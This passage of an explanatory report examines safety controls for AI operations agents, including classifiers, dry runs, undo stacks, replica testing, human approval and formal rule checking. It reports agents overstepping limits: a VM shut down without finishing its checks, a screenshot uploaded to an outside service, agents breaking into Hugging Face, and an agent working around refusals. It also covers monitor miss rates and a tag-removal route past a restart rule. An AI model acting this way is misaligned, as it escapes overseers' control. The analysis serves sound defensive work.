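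Actus seems well designed for the problem, and its checks apply equally to engineers and agents. But the only account of it comes from Google, which gives no figures for how often Actus refuses a request, lowers its autonomy level or lets a harmful request through. Its risk scores also depend on what Google knows about past failures. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, a system called AI Insights continuously reviews known incidents so that agents can learn about the risks.

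### What a dry run can show

Google requires dry-run support in every system that agents use. Kubernetes already supports dry runs by processing a request and returning the result without saving anything. Chen and colleagues show this result to their agent, which can then proceed, correct the command or drop it.

A Kubernetes dry run catches malformed commands and shows what the new configuration would be, but it doesn't start the program. It would have accepted the 20-mebibyte memory limit that took down the order service in Microsoft's demonstration, because that is a valid setting. Chen and colleagues' agent sometimes replaced a program's image, the package Kubernetes starts it from, with one whose name the model had made up. A dry run would probably accept that too, since Kubernetes doesn't fetch the image until it starts the program.

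Google also wants a dry run to predict the outcome and the blast radius. That requires a model of how the system behaves, such as the capacity calculation for a drain. The prediction can go out of date if traffic rises between the dry run and the change.

### Guards that judge each action

Microsoft is building a guard for Azure SRE Agent that runs outside the agent's reasoning loop and scores the operation, the target and the evidence together. A low-risk action with current evidence from more than one source goes ahead, while an action that has a critical target or weak evidence waits for a person. The guard would probably have stopped the agent that shut down a virtual machine without finishing its safety checks, because the missing checks would have counted against the action.

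Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and has published no error rates for it. Its account is also unclear about how much the guard is used. Microsoft says that every production change currently needs approval, but also that the guard "already unlocks" investigations in which the agent takes low-risk actions alone.

Requiring evidence from several independent sources is difficult because an attacker who can write one false log entry can usually write ten, or cause matching errors in two services. The guard would have to identify which sources outsiders can influence and avoid counting them as independent.

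Anthropic has published error rates for a comparable control in its coding agent, Claude Code. In the agent's "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing files within the project need no check, while shell commands and most other actions go to the classifier. A fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged.

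The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, so the true two-stage miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The full classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

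Later tests gave different rates because they used different actions, so an operator can't assume that any of the rates will hold for its own incidents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that researchers planted in 1,053 coding sessions. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately vague operations tasks and found that auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked.

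In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise overwriting the history of a shared branch. This weakness matters more for operations agents, because an agent responding to an alert has no user request to compare its actions with. The operator would have to write down in advance what the agent may do in response to each kind of alert.

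Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. This prevents those explanations, or text planted in a log, from misleading it. But such a classifier would receive the command to shut down a virtual machine without any information about the logging service failure that made the command unsafe. Microsoft's guard needs to read that information, which gives attackers a way to mislead it.

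A possible compromise is to have ordinary software collect a few facts and pass only those to the guard. Anthropic has moved in this direction by giving its classifier the current status of the code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. In operations, the facts might include which safety checks completed and how many services depend on the target.

Anthropic says that in one of its own long sessions, the classifier stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs containers). The company still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

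### STRATUS and the undo stack

Chen and colleagues designed STRATUS to check whether a repair has helped and to undo it if the system is worse off. They measure the severity of a system's state s as

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of alerts, V is the number of broken service commitments, L is the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights w set their relative importance. A complete outage has infinite severity.

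In STRATUS, the agent records the system's state, then runs a plan of at most 20 commands. If severity afterwards is no higher than before, the change stays. Otherwise STRATUS restores the recorded state and the agent can try another plan. Severity after any number of plans therefore can't exceed its starting level, a property Chen and colleagues call transactional no-regression.

Each time the agent changes an object, STRATUS saves the object's previous state on a stack. To undo a plan, it restores these states in reverse order, starting with the newest. It blocks actions that it cannot reverse, such as deleting a whole namespace (a named division of a Kubernetes cluster), and replaces some others with reversible ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

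The tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o and two collections of simulated incidents, AIOpsLab and ITBench. The table shows how many incidents each version of STRATUS resolved.

| Version | AIOpsLab (13 incidents) | ITBench (18 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 | 2 |
| Several attempts, no undo | 3 | 9 |
| Several attempts, with undo | 9 | 9 |

On AIOpsLab, undoing failed repairs made a large difference, because without it each new attempt started from whatever state the last one had left behind. Undoing repairs made no difference on ITBench. In eight of the incidents there, restarting the affected programs removed the artificial fault, so the agent didn't need complicated repairs. A real configuration error would usually survive a restart. Newer models may need fewer attempts and so gain less from undo, but the samples are too small to predict how much less.

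The guarantee is limited in production because it covers severity only at the end of each plan. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a bad program image raises severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before STRATUS restores it to 15. They call the higher values hidden because the other agents never see them, but customers would notice the effects. STRATUS retried at least once in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab incidents, and at least five times in more than 30%. On a live service, each failed attempt could cause another short outage.

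The severity score also misses harm that raises no alert. If planted text persuades the agent to weaken a security setting, the alerts and machines may look no worse, in which case STRATUS will keep the change. Using several health checks does help with ordinary faults. In one test, every pod looked healthy although the service was running the wrong program, so an agent that checked only the pods would have stopped too early. STRATUS also sent test requests, found that 115 of 117 failed, and went on to find the fault.

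Finally, the proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. STRATUS can use a lock to make its own agents take turns, but the lock doesn't appear to cover changes made by engineers or other automation. If an engineer corrects a setting while the agent is working, restoring the earlier state could erase the correction. Actus's check for concurrent actions addresses this problem, as long as everyone makes changes through Actus.

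*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey that includes STRATUS, concludes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

### GuardedAct and the replica

A bad change is undone only after it has affected users, so Cai and colleagues' system, GuardedAct, tries each repair in a replica first. The model can propose only five types of action: restart, drain, traffic shifting, rate limiting and configuration rollback. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes a similar restriction, with seven types of action and a separate component that validates each proposal before it runs. A fixed set of actions is much easier to simulate than arbitrary commands.

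The replica contains a simple stand-in, or stub, for each service. The stubs replay the last five minutes of measurements, and GuardedAct simulates 60 seconds of the proposed action's effects. It counts a service as degraded while its slowest requests take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The blast radius of action a is

B(a) = Σ w(s) · p(s | a)

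where w(s) is the share of traffic weight given to service s, and p(s | a) is the fraction of the simulated time for which that service is degraded. The sum covers services within three steps of the target in the map of dependencies.

GuardedAct then calculates its rollback confidence:

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / B_max) · (1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident, and r is a fixed score for how easily someone can reverse that type of action. If RC is at least the threshold θ, GuardedAct runs the repair. Otherwise a person reviews it. Rearranging the formula shows that a repair passes when

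B(a) / B_max ≤ (1 − θ) / (1 − r)

At the default threshold of 0.6, this gives the following limits.

| Repair | Reversibility r | Largest blast radius that passes, as a share of B_max |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | 100% |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | 73% |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 57% |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% |

A configuration rollback therefore scores at least 0.9 and always passes, however much damage the replica predicts. The simulation could affect the decision only if the threshold were above 0.9.

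The comparison with B_max also makes the gate relative, so if every proposed repair is dangerous, the least dangerous may still pass. If the model proposes only one repair, that repair has the largest blast radius by definition, so the gate will send even a harmless restart to a person. A fixed limit on predicted damage would avoid both problems, but the operator would have to choose it.

Cai and colleagues ran 500 trials with five types of fault in a sample social network. A model that acted without checks restored the service in 64% of trials and degraded 25.6% of the services that had been healthy. Restricting it to the five types of action improved these figures to 78% and 14.2%. The full system restored the service in 87.4% of trials, degraded 5.2% of healthy services, and sent 35% of actions to a person. The simulation added about eight seconds per action, a small delay in most outages.

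The threshold sets how much harm an operator accepts in exchange for faster repairs. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to under 2%. But recovery within five minutes fell from 94% to 65%, and the share of actions sent to a person rose from 5% to 80%. Cai and colleagues recommend a threshold between 0.55 and 0.70.

These results are hard to reconcile with another of Cai and colleagues' tests. Removing the gate reduced recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points, which they attribute to risky actions causing further failures. Yet at a threshold of 0.3 the gate stops only 5% of actions, and recovery was higher than at the default. Letting that 5% through would have to lower recovery by more than 20 points. They also don't say who reviewed the actions sent to a person or how long the reviews took, so some of GuardedAct's advantage may come from human help that the other systems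 didn't have.

### How faithful must a replica be?

A replica has to reproduce whatever would make the change harmful. For a drain, it may need little more than the traffic, the capacity of each site and the connections between services, so stubs could be enough. For a new memory limit, it has to run the real program under a realistic load. For a change to a database's structure, it needs data like the live data, including unusual records that have been forgotten.

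GuardedAct's stubs only replay measurements, so they can't reveal a bug in a service's code. The prediction also depends on a complete map of dependencies. If the map omits the payment service's reliance on a cache, restarting the cache will appear safe for payments. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that an action on the wrong service can look safe in the replica and run automatically. Even if the action does no harm, it wastes time while the outage continues.

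A more faithful copy of production costs more and can create new risks. If it holds real customer data, it needs the same protection as production. It must also be kept separate from production. PocketOS's staging environment was not separate.

Another option is to test on a small part of production. In an example from Bilal and colleagues, an agent's change goes through policy checks and then a canary rollout, which applies it to a small share of the live system first and reverses it if certain measurements get worse. Testing on the real system solves the problem of fidelity but puts some users at risk. It also doesn't suit every repair. For example, an operator who drains 5% of a site's traffic learns little about whether the other sites can handle the rest.

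Operators can measure a replica's fidelity by comparing its predictions with what happens after each change. This would reveal harmful changes that were predicted to be safe, but it would miss safe changes that the gate had wrongly blocked, unless people approved some of them or tried them in a more complete test system.

### Where undoing fails

STRATUS can restore a Kubernetes setting because it records the old one. Deleted data can be recovered only from a backup, and restoring a database from even a good backup loses any orders customers have placed since it was made.

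Nobody can undo a leak. When Azure SRE Agent uploaded a screenshot to an outside service, deleting it from Microsoft's systems would not have removed the outside copy. An operator can make a leaked password useless by replacing it, but can't do the same for a customer's medical record. A second email can correct a mistaken one, but someone may already have acted on the first. Chen and colleagues accept that actions involving outside systems may need a compensating step instead of a return to the earlier state.

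*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that checks for harm after each of an agent's actions, has the agent contain and repair any harm found, and then adds a rule to block similar plans in future. If an agent copies a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, for example, the system tells it to delete the copy and check for others. Detection, repair and prevention each succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the tests covered coding, computer-use and embodied agents (which act in a physical or simulated space), not operations agents. The agent both judges whether harm has occurred and performs the repair, so a confused agent may do both badly. Some harm also can't be undone this way, since deleting the copied file doesn't reverse the exposure if somebody has already read it.

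Rolling software back to an earlier version can cause harm even when the rollback works perfectly. Google Cloud cites rollbacks as an example of an action that is generally safe but not in every situation. Suppose a company releases 30 changes in a day and the fifth contains a bug. Returning to the version before the fifth removes the bug along with the next 25 changes, one of which may have closed a security hole. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call this the Intervening Pull Request Problem (a pull request is a proposed code change) and expect it to get worse as AI increases the number of changes. GuardedAct gives configuration rollbacks its highest score for reversibility, but that score measures how easily someone can reverse the rollback, not what the rollback removes.

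Google's preferred alternative is to switch off only the faulty feature, which works if its developers built in a switch. Otherwise Google proposes to "fix forward", with AI writing and deploying a patch during the incident. This keeps the other 25 changes, but the patch is new code that has never run in production, so it needs more checking than a rollback to a version that has worked there. Engineers have the least time for that checking during an incident.

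## Does a person's approval make the agent's actions safe?

Many checks on an operations agent leave the final decision to a person. Google's Actus does this when a repair looks risky, GuardedAct did it for 35% of actions in its tests, and AWS requires approval for every change. The safety this adds depends on how well people judge the requests.

One reason to ask a person for approval is that they can catch the agent's mistakes. If an agent proposed a wrong repair in 5% of incidents and the engineer reviewing it caught half of those, only 2.5% of incidents would get a wrong repair. But the engineer has to judge the repair independently, because an engineer who reads only the agent's explanation will tend to repeat the agent's mistakes.

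An approver may also know things that nobody wrote down. In the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, gives the example of a team that never tested its backup database. Claude doesn't know why, but someone on the team might, and would hesitate before approving a switch to that database.

Approval also makes someone accountable for the change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that, after a series of outages, Amazon began requiring senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it has no such requirement. Such a rule gives approvers a reason to read carefully, but it doesn't provide the time or information they need to do so.

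### How often people catch a bad request

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work with the agent, and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

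An on-call engineer would probably do better than the testers, who worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing prompts with its automatic classifier. But the decline over a session fits what engineers say about themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they would read nothing if a task were due in three hours. More encouragingly for operations, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges.

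Anthropic's figures also show that a tired reviewer adds little to an automatic check. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those 116, or about 5%. They should have caught about 16 if their mistakes were independent of the classifier's.

Reviewers did much better in other studies. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The volunteers stopped 45% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt and 76% with the best of four designs. Yan (*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 2026) had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Yan's figures imply that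 people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, slightly more than an automated reviewer did.

The difference may come from how common the bad requests were. They made up half of the requests in one study and more than a third in the other, so participants had reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a session. A good operations agent is closer to Anthropic's case because it rarely makes bad requests, and as it improves, its approvers get less practice in rejecting them.

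Yan let some participants settle decisions in advance by setting a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves. These participants blocked less overreach than those without rules, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

### Automation bias and its limits

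Researchers described this problem long before AI agents existed. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the older human-factors research, which separates errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Approval can only prevent errors of commission. If an agent finds one fault and overlooks another, the approver gets a reasonable request to repair the first and isn't told about the second.

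In a randomised trial with 2,784 participants, described in the safety report, people corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra work. Rejecting a repair during an outage creates a lot of extra work, because the engineer usually has to find another one.

However, people don't accept everything a machine suggests. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts examined tissue samples and gave their own estimate before seeing the AI's. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong advice in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

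The evidence is mixed on whether being woken at night impairs judgment. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* describes impaired decisions and problem-solving just after waking, particularly for people woken between about 3 and 5 a.m. In some studies the effect wore off within minutes, and in others it lasted up to two hours. But *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found that people woken at night were no more influenced by a suggested number when making estimates than people tested by day, although they reported making less effort. These studies didn't measure how well people judge something like a database change just after waking, so they don't show whether an operator can rely on approvals given at 4 a.m.

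### When is approval worth the wait?

A simple model can illustrate the trade-off. Let:

- w be the extra minutes of outage while the agent waits for approval
- q be the chance that the proposed action is wrong
- D be the minutes of outage that a wrong action adds
- c be the share of wrong actions that the approver catches.

Acting at once adds q × D minutes on average. Waiting adds w + q × (1 − c) × D, because some wrong actions still get through. Acting at once is therefore better only if

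q × c × D < w

Suppose approval takes 10 minutes, a wrong action adds 240 minutes, and the approver catches half of the wrong actions. Then q must be below 10 / (0.5 × 240), or about 8.3%. The next table keeps w and D the same and uses catch rates from the studies.

| Catch rate | c | Acting at once is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, on commands the classifier missed | 0.05 | 83% |
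| Anthropic's testers, on all dangerous commands | 0.136 | 31% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 0.45 | 9.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best design | 0.76 | 5.5% |

A high threshold means only that approval isn't worth the wait, and the agent may still be unsafe. If approvers catch errors at the rate Anthropic's testers did, the formula shows that acting at once is better than waiting, even for an agent that is wrong a quarter of the time. Such an agent would add an average of an hour of outage per action, so it shouldn't be making repairs at all.

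The wait matters as much as the catch rate. Ten minutes is plausible if the engineer has to wake up and find a laptop. An engineer already working on the incident might decide in half a minute, which is about how long the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took. With w = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the threshold falls to about 0.4%, so approval is nearly always worth having. An operator could reasonably require approval during the day and let the agent make the same repair alone at night. But D may be larger at night, when nobody is around to notice that a repair has gone wrong.

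The formula leaves out good repairs that people reject. If people reject a share r of these repairs and each rejection loses M minutes, waiting adds another (1 − q) × r × M minutes. Even with the best design, volunteers rejected 14% of the legitimate requests. If each rejection lost 30 minutes, the threshold in the last row would rise from 5.5% to about 7.7%.

It also treats all wrong actions as equally easy to catch. Approvers are likely to miss the ones that look most sensible, and those may take the longest to diagnose.

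### Losses that no number of minutes can express

The model measures all harm in minutes of outage, which works for a bad restart but not for a deleted database with no backup. Suppose one wrong action in 100 destroys data for good, and the operator considers this as bad as a year offline, or 525,600 minutes. The average D rises from 240 minutes to about 5,500, and with w = 10 and c = 0.5 the threshold falls from 8.3% to about 0.36%. The threshold then depends almost entirely on the one-year figure, which is a guess.

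For some companies, no finite figure for the loss would be right. A company that permanently loses its customer records, as PocketOS nearly did, can't make up for it with quick repairs in later incidents. If the loss counts as infinite, neither acting at once nor waiting for an approver who misses some wrong actions is acceptable. The operator has to make the loss impossible by blocking the operation or keeping backups the agent can't reach.

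Microsoft's *Set autonomy boundaries and human control points*, a training page for engineers, allows an agent to act alone only if the action is easy to reverse and its blast radius is low. If an action is hard to reverse and could do more than minor damage, the agent should only suggest it, and a person should carry it out. The agent then has no permission to take the action itself, but an engineer in a hurry may still paste in the suggested command without checking it.

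### Who should respond first?

Requiring approval for every action causes delay, and Microsoft objects that it also means "the human is still operating the system one click at a time". Boris Tane (2026) goes further in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, arguing that agents should be on call, with engineers as backup. Teams set their alert thresholds high because waking an engineer is disruptive. An agent could investigate every small deviation, close the false alarms, fix what it can, and page an engineer only when it is stuck. Tane is building a company on this idea.

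Google designed AI Operator as the first responder to production alerts. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes a team that has used Claude as its first responder for several months. The team runs continuous integration, the automated building and testing of code changes. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. One evening an engineer learned that about 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced this to a feature switched on that morning, and the engineer's colleague switched it off. People still review and merge the code fixes that Claude writes. Mistakes in this system mostly delay Anthropic's own developers, so it is an easier place to start than a service customers use.

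Palcuie, who works on the service that customers use, asked in March 2026 whether Claude fixes that service's incidents and answered "no", but calls models superhuman at reading logs. On New Year's Eve, Claude investigated what looked like an ordinary image-processing bug and found that about 200 accounts were all sending exactly 22 images. It then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, most of them dormant, and concluded they were fraudulent. Palcuie would have filed a bug report and gone no further.

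Claude was much worse at finding causes. Its servers keep a cache of the work done on each conversation. When they lose the cache, they redo that work, and the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear. Claude repeatedly concluded that demand had risen and recommended more servers, but the engineers needed to repair the cache. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A written note could fix this case, but Palcuie expected Claude to confuse correlation with cause in other cases too. Models have improved since March, so the error may be rarer now.

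The example also shows how approval can fail. Adding servers is easy to reverse and sounds like a sensible response to rising demand. Palcuie recognised the mistake from earlier outages, but thought a new colleague would believe the explanation at once.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a reply to Tane, Lorin Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will resolve many incidents but worries about the complex ones they can't. In this scenario, the agents try a repair, make things worse, and try again. People who step in then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have done, possibly while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein cites OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face in July 2026 as evidence that agents pursue goals in ways people don't expect. The break-in is a reason to take the scenario seriously, but it is little help in estimating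 how often it will happen.

Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will ask for help in time. Palcuie's example favours Hochstein, since Claude was confident in the wrong diagnosis and so had no reason to page anyone. Operators can reduce this risk by having an engineer paged after the first failed repair, whether or not the agent asks for help. Google's AI Operator instead investigates again by itself first.

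### If engineers stop fixing things

Palcuie asks what an engineer learns when Claude finds the fault and suggests a rollback, the engineer approves it, and it works. Senior engineers are good at incidents because they have been through many. If agents take the easy incidents, junior engineers lose their training, and the first outage they handle alone may be one the agent has already failed to fix. Senior engineers also lose some motivation to remove the underlying faults, because those faults no longer wake them up.

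Papapanagiotou and colleagues take the opposite view. They write that "attempting to artificially preserve unscalable manual intervention skills is counterproductive". Instead, they want engineers to design safety limits, check evaluation data and govern agents. They also see human approval of an agent's repairs as partly a temporary stage, until engineers trust the safety checks.

They are probably right that few people will need to be good at typing commands by hand. But Google's own plan depends on people who can judge whether a diagnosis makes sense. Google tests its agents against "Golden Data", records of the right response to past incidents, verified by human experts. An expert who hasn't handled an outage for years will be worse at deciding what the right response was. In the cost model, c would fall over time, especially for the unusual incidents in which the agent is most likely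 to be wrong.

One way to keep the skill is to hide the agent's answer in some incidents until engineers have written down their own. *Trusting the Tool* reports that deciding before seeing a machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, and the practice would also let the operator estimate how often the agent is wrong. Tane suggests a similar trial, in which an agent with read access investigates a team's noisiest alert for two weeks while the team counts how often its engineers concluded anything the agent didn't. But the agent posts its conclusion before any engineer looks, so the engineers are likely to agree with it too often. Hiding the agent's answer slows the response somewhat, which is a reason to do it mostly in minor incidents.

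### What an approver needs to see

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Many prompts show only a command. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

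An approver needs to know the target of the change, the evidence for it, its predicted effect and the way back. Take the virtual machine that Azure SRE Agent shut down after only three of its five safety checks. A useful request might have looked like this, with some details invented:

- **Target:** one production machine, on which two other services depend.
- **Evidence:** three checks passed. The other two could not run because the logging service is unavailable.
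- **Predicted effect:** the machine stops and both services lose their connection to it.
- **Way back:** an engineer can restart the machine in about five minutes, but files on its temporary disk will be gone.

Most engineers would refuse this request or at least ask about the missing checks, but a prompt that showed only the command and the machine's name would give them no reason to.

Ordinary software should fill in as much of the approval request as it can, because an agent that has misunderstood the situation will describe it wrongly. Google's dry runs are meant partly for human reviewers. The best design in Hossain and colleagues' study takes its facts from a recorder that doesn't rely on the agent's account. This design quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact action and its combined effect with earlier steps, and links each claim to the events behind it.

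A step that looks harmless can complete a harmful sequence, so the combined effect of an agent's actions matters. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report and then asks to send the auditor the report. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and only the agent's earlier steps show that the report contains raw invoice data.

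Most of the improvement in that study came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell from 55% with the conventional prompt to 32.5% with a full log of events in time order. Organising the same facts around their consequences lowered the figure to 24.2%, but the study was too small to rule out chance for this further drop. The organised version took slightly less time to read than the log, but did no better for violations that depended on a chain of steps. In a separate test, the software behind it missed about 11% of violations, which an approver relying on its summary might never notice.

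Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether an action can be rolled back and how, with stronger warnings when it can't. Sending fewer requests should also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users surely reject some plans over taste rather than danger, but they do seem to read them. Microsoft warns that if people approve only the plan, everything after it runs unchecked, so the harness would have to stop the agent when it departs from the approved plan.

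Approvers also need a way to refuse more than the specific command they are shown. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. An engineer who refuses to let an agent restart a database may mean that a restart is the wrong repair, or that nobody should touch the database until the morning. If the prompt offers only "approve" and "deny", the agent has to guess which the engineer meant.

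## What can be proved about an agent's limits?

Human approvers miss many bad requests, and they miss more as they tire. Software applies a rule the same way every time, but the operator still has to check whether the rules together prevent what they should. AWS and several research projects check this with automated reasoning, in which software works out by formal logic what must be true if the rules and certain assumptions hold.

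The main tool is a program called an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. As *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains, the solver takes a logical formula and returns either values that make it true or a proof that no such values exist. To check an agent's rules, an engineer gives the solver a formula meaning "the rules permit this request, and the request breaks the requirement". The solver then either produces such a request or proves that there isn't one.

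A test, by contrast, shows only what happened to the requests it included. An agent that can make 40 different calls has 40⁵, or about 102 million, possible sequences of five calls, and no team will test them all. The solver works on the formula as a whole, so it doesn't have to check each sequence separately.

### A server tagged "critical"

Suppose an operator writes three rules:

1. The agent may restart any server.
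2. The agent may change the tags on any server.
3. The agent may not restart a server tagged "critical". This rule overrides rule 1.

The operator's requirement is that the agent never restarts a server that the operator has marked as critical. For a single request, let r mean that the agent asks for a restart, t that it asks for a tag change, and c that the server has the "critical" tag. The rules permit a request when

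(r or t) and not (r and c)

and a request breaks the requirement when

r and c

The two formulas can't both be true, because the first excludes exactly what the second describes. The solver proves this, and the rules pass the check.

A check of sequences gives a different answer because one call can change c before the next. The engineer now starts with a critical server and asks whether two permitted calls can end in a restart. The solver finds this sequence:

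| Call | Tag at that moment | Why the rules permit it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tag | "critical" | Rule 2 allows any tag change |
| Restart the server | None | Rule 3 no longer applies |

An agent that was only trying to get past a failed restart might well do this.

The repaired rule 3 reads: "The agent may not restart a server tagged 'critical' or change any of its tags." A critical server now stays critical whatever the agent does, and the agent can't restart it while it is critical. This argument holds for sequences of calls of any length. Solvers often check sequences only up to a chosen length, which is called bounded model checking. With a limit of one call, the original rules would have passed.

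The repair also stops the agent from adding harmless tags to a critical server. The operator could instead forbid only the removal of the "critical" tag, but some tools replace all of a server's tags at once, so a call that adds a tag might remove the "critical" one. The proof assumes that nobody else changes the tags. If a second agent can change tags but not restart servers, the two agents together can restart a critical server, though neither could alone.

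### From access policies to Cedar

AWS used automated reasoning on ordinary access policies long before it applied the method to agents. AWS explains that its Zelkova engine uses SMT solving to check policies for identities and stored files, and that Zelkova underlies IAM Access Analyzer, which shows customers who can reach their resources. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that another AWS feature uses automated reasoning to check whether a storage bucket is open to the internet.

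AWS later designed a policy language, Cedar, that solvers can analyse easily. A Cedar request specifies who is asking to do what, on which resource and in what context. According to *AutoCedar* (2026), Cedar permits a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. A solver can determine whether one Cedar policy allows anything that another doesn't. An engineer who edits a rule during an outage could use this to find out what the edit lets through.

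AWS already uses Cedar to restrict agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running them. A gateway passes each agent's calls to its tools. Once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call the policy doesn't permit, although AWS says this covers only tool traffic that goes through the gateway.

Cedar evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which turns written instructions into Cedar rules, leaves rules about the order of actions to future research. All the rules in the server example, including the repaired one, could be written in Cedar. But an engineer who checked only single requests would not have learned that the rule needed repair.

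### AWS Greenlight

AWS released Greenlight in preview on 1 December 2026. The customer chooses which tools and network destinations an agent may use, and Greenlight denies the rest. A language model drafts rules from source material the customer selects, such as security standards, runbooks (written operations procedures) and logs of the agent's past tool calls. According to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), which cites IT Pro's coverage of the launch, Greenlight also has a starting set of rules against things like data sharing and privilege escalation, in which an agent gains more access than it should have.

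Greenlight then uses automated reasoning to look for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, the customer can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. Approved rules go to the AgentCore gateway or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Pogorelec reports that both enforce the rules outside the harness, where the agent can't change them. AWS's session policies also restrict an agent from outside, but each covers a single approved change, whereas Greenlight's rules cover everything the agent does through the gateway or sandbox.

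The analyst Frank Dickson points out in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) ("AWS launches Greenlight"), a Chinese trade report, that enforcing rules outside the agent isn't new. AgentCore's Cedar policies already did this, as does a toolkit Microsoft released in April. Dickson identifies three additions: the solver searches through the orders in which the agent could call its tools, rules can depend on what has already happened in a task, and the service looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. The server example depends on the first and third. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, also describes a search for risky combinations of access.

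AWS plans to support systems of several agents but has not released this, so the case where two agents share the work of untagging and restarting a server may not be covered yet. An operator who buys a ready-made operations agent should also ask whether the agent's calls go through the gateway or the sandbox.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Several research systems also check each call an agent makes against its earlier actions. *Soteria* (2026) gives each tool a contract, made up of a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition that relates the inputs to the result. It also sets rules for whole sequences of calls. For example, an agent may cancel a reservation only if it has first looked up that same reservation. An operator could write a similar rule for the virtual machine that Azure SRE Agent shut down after three of its five safety checks. The rule would block a shutdown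 until all five checks had succeeded for that machine.

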